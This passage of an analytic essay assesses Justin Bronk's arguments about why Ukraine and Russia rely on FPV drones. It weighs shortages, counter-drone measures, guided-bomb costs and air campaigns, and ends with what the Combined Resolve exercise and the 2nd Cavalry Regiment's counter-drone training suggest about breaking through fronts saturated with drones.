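Bronk thinks Ukraine turned to drones largely because it ran short of soldiers, shells and heavy weapons. His RUSI colleague Jack Watling similarly says in Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield* that drones play a critical role but are not in themselves the future. Sceptics had argued much the same after Nagorno-Karabakh.

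Shortages only partly explain why the two armies use so many drones. Ukraine adopted FPV drones partly because it lacked shells. But Russia had more shells, bombs and soldiers, and it still planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026. Bronk himself notes that Russia fields even more drones than Ukraine. Since Russia had alternatives, it must find drones useful in their own right. Neither army controls the air over the front, which fits Bronk's fourth argument better than his claim about shortages.

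His first argument has weakened since he wrote it. Much of Russia's defence consisted of jammers, many of which are now less useful because drones can use fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance. Nets, guns and armour cages still work, as does hunting the drone operators. Bronk says this was already killing more and more Ukrainian crews in 2025, and Watson's company found it effective in Germany.

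The campaign against the roads to Crimea also weakens the third argument, at least in part. Militaries used to cut supply routes far behind the front with aircraft and missiles, but in 2026 Ukraine was doing it with propeller drones. Farrell cautions that Ukraine's advantage there may not last.

Bronk makes a stronger case for guided bombs, which he prices at $20,000 to $30,000 each. Destroying a tank takes perhaps $1,500 to $4,000 worth of FPV drones, so drones are cheaper for that job even before counting the cost of the jet. But no FPV drone can wreck a factory, a bunker or a command post, and one aircraft can destroy several in a single flight. One of the bombs he names, the GBU-38, steers by satellite, and Russian jamming has badly reduced the accuracy of satellite-guided rockets, so the true cost per target may be higher than his figure implies.

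His plan depends on reaching those targets. In the war with Iran, the best recent test of attacking launchers and factories from the air, strikes cut Iran's daily launches by more than 80 percent but did not end them. Russia would be a far harder target. Its air defences are stronger, its main Geran factory lies more than 1,000 kilometres from NATO territory, and bombing it would risk nuclear escalation. FPV drones come from many small workshops, and their crews launch them from cellars and tree lines, so pilots would struggle to find them. Even if the air campaign succeeded, NATO's soldiers would face the same drones as the Ukrainians for its first days or weeks. Bronk accepts this, and calls counter-drone defence a "theatre-entry standard" for NATO armies, meaning the minimum they need before joining such a war. Both sides of the dispute can therefore support unit self-protection, but they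 disagree about which weapons should do the killing.

Some American officers told the Wall Street Journal that drones are so deadly in Ukraine because the front is static, and that tanks will matter again once armies start to move. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, argues that drones are what made the front static. The results of Combined Resolve partly support both views. Movement revealed the American vehicles, as Zaluzhnyi would expect, but there were fewer drones when the Americans attacked the drone crews. The 2nd Cavalry Regiment is now building on the second result by training a battalion to take counter-drone weapons with it as it breaks through a front full of drones. In August 2026, Russia and Ukraine were both still looking for a way to make such a breakthrough.
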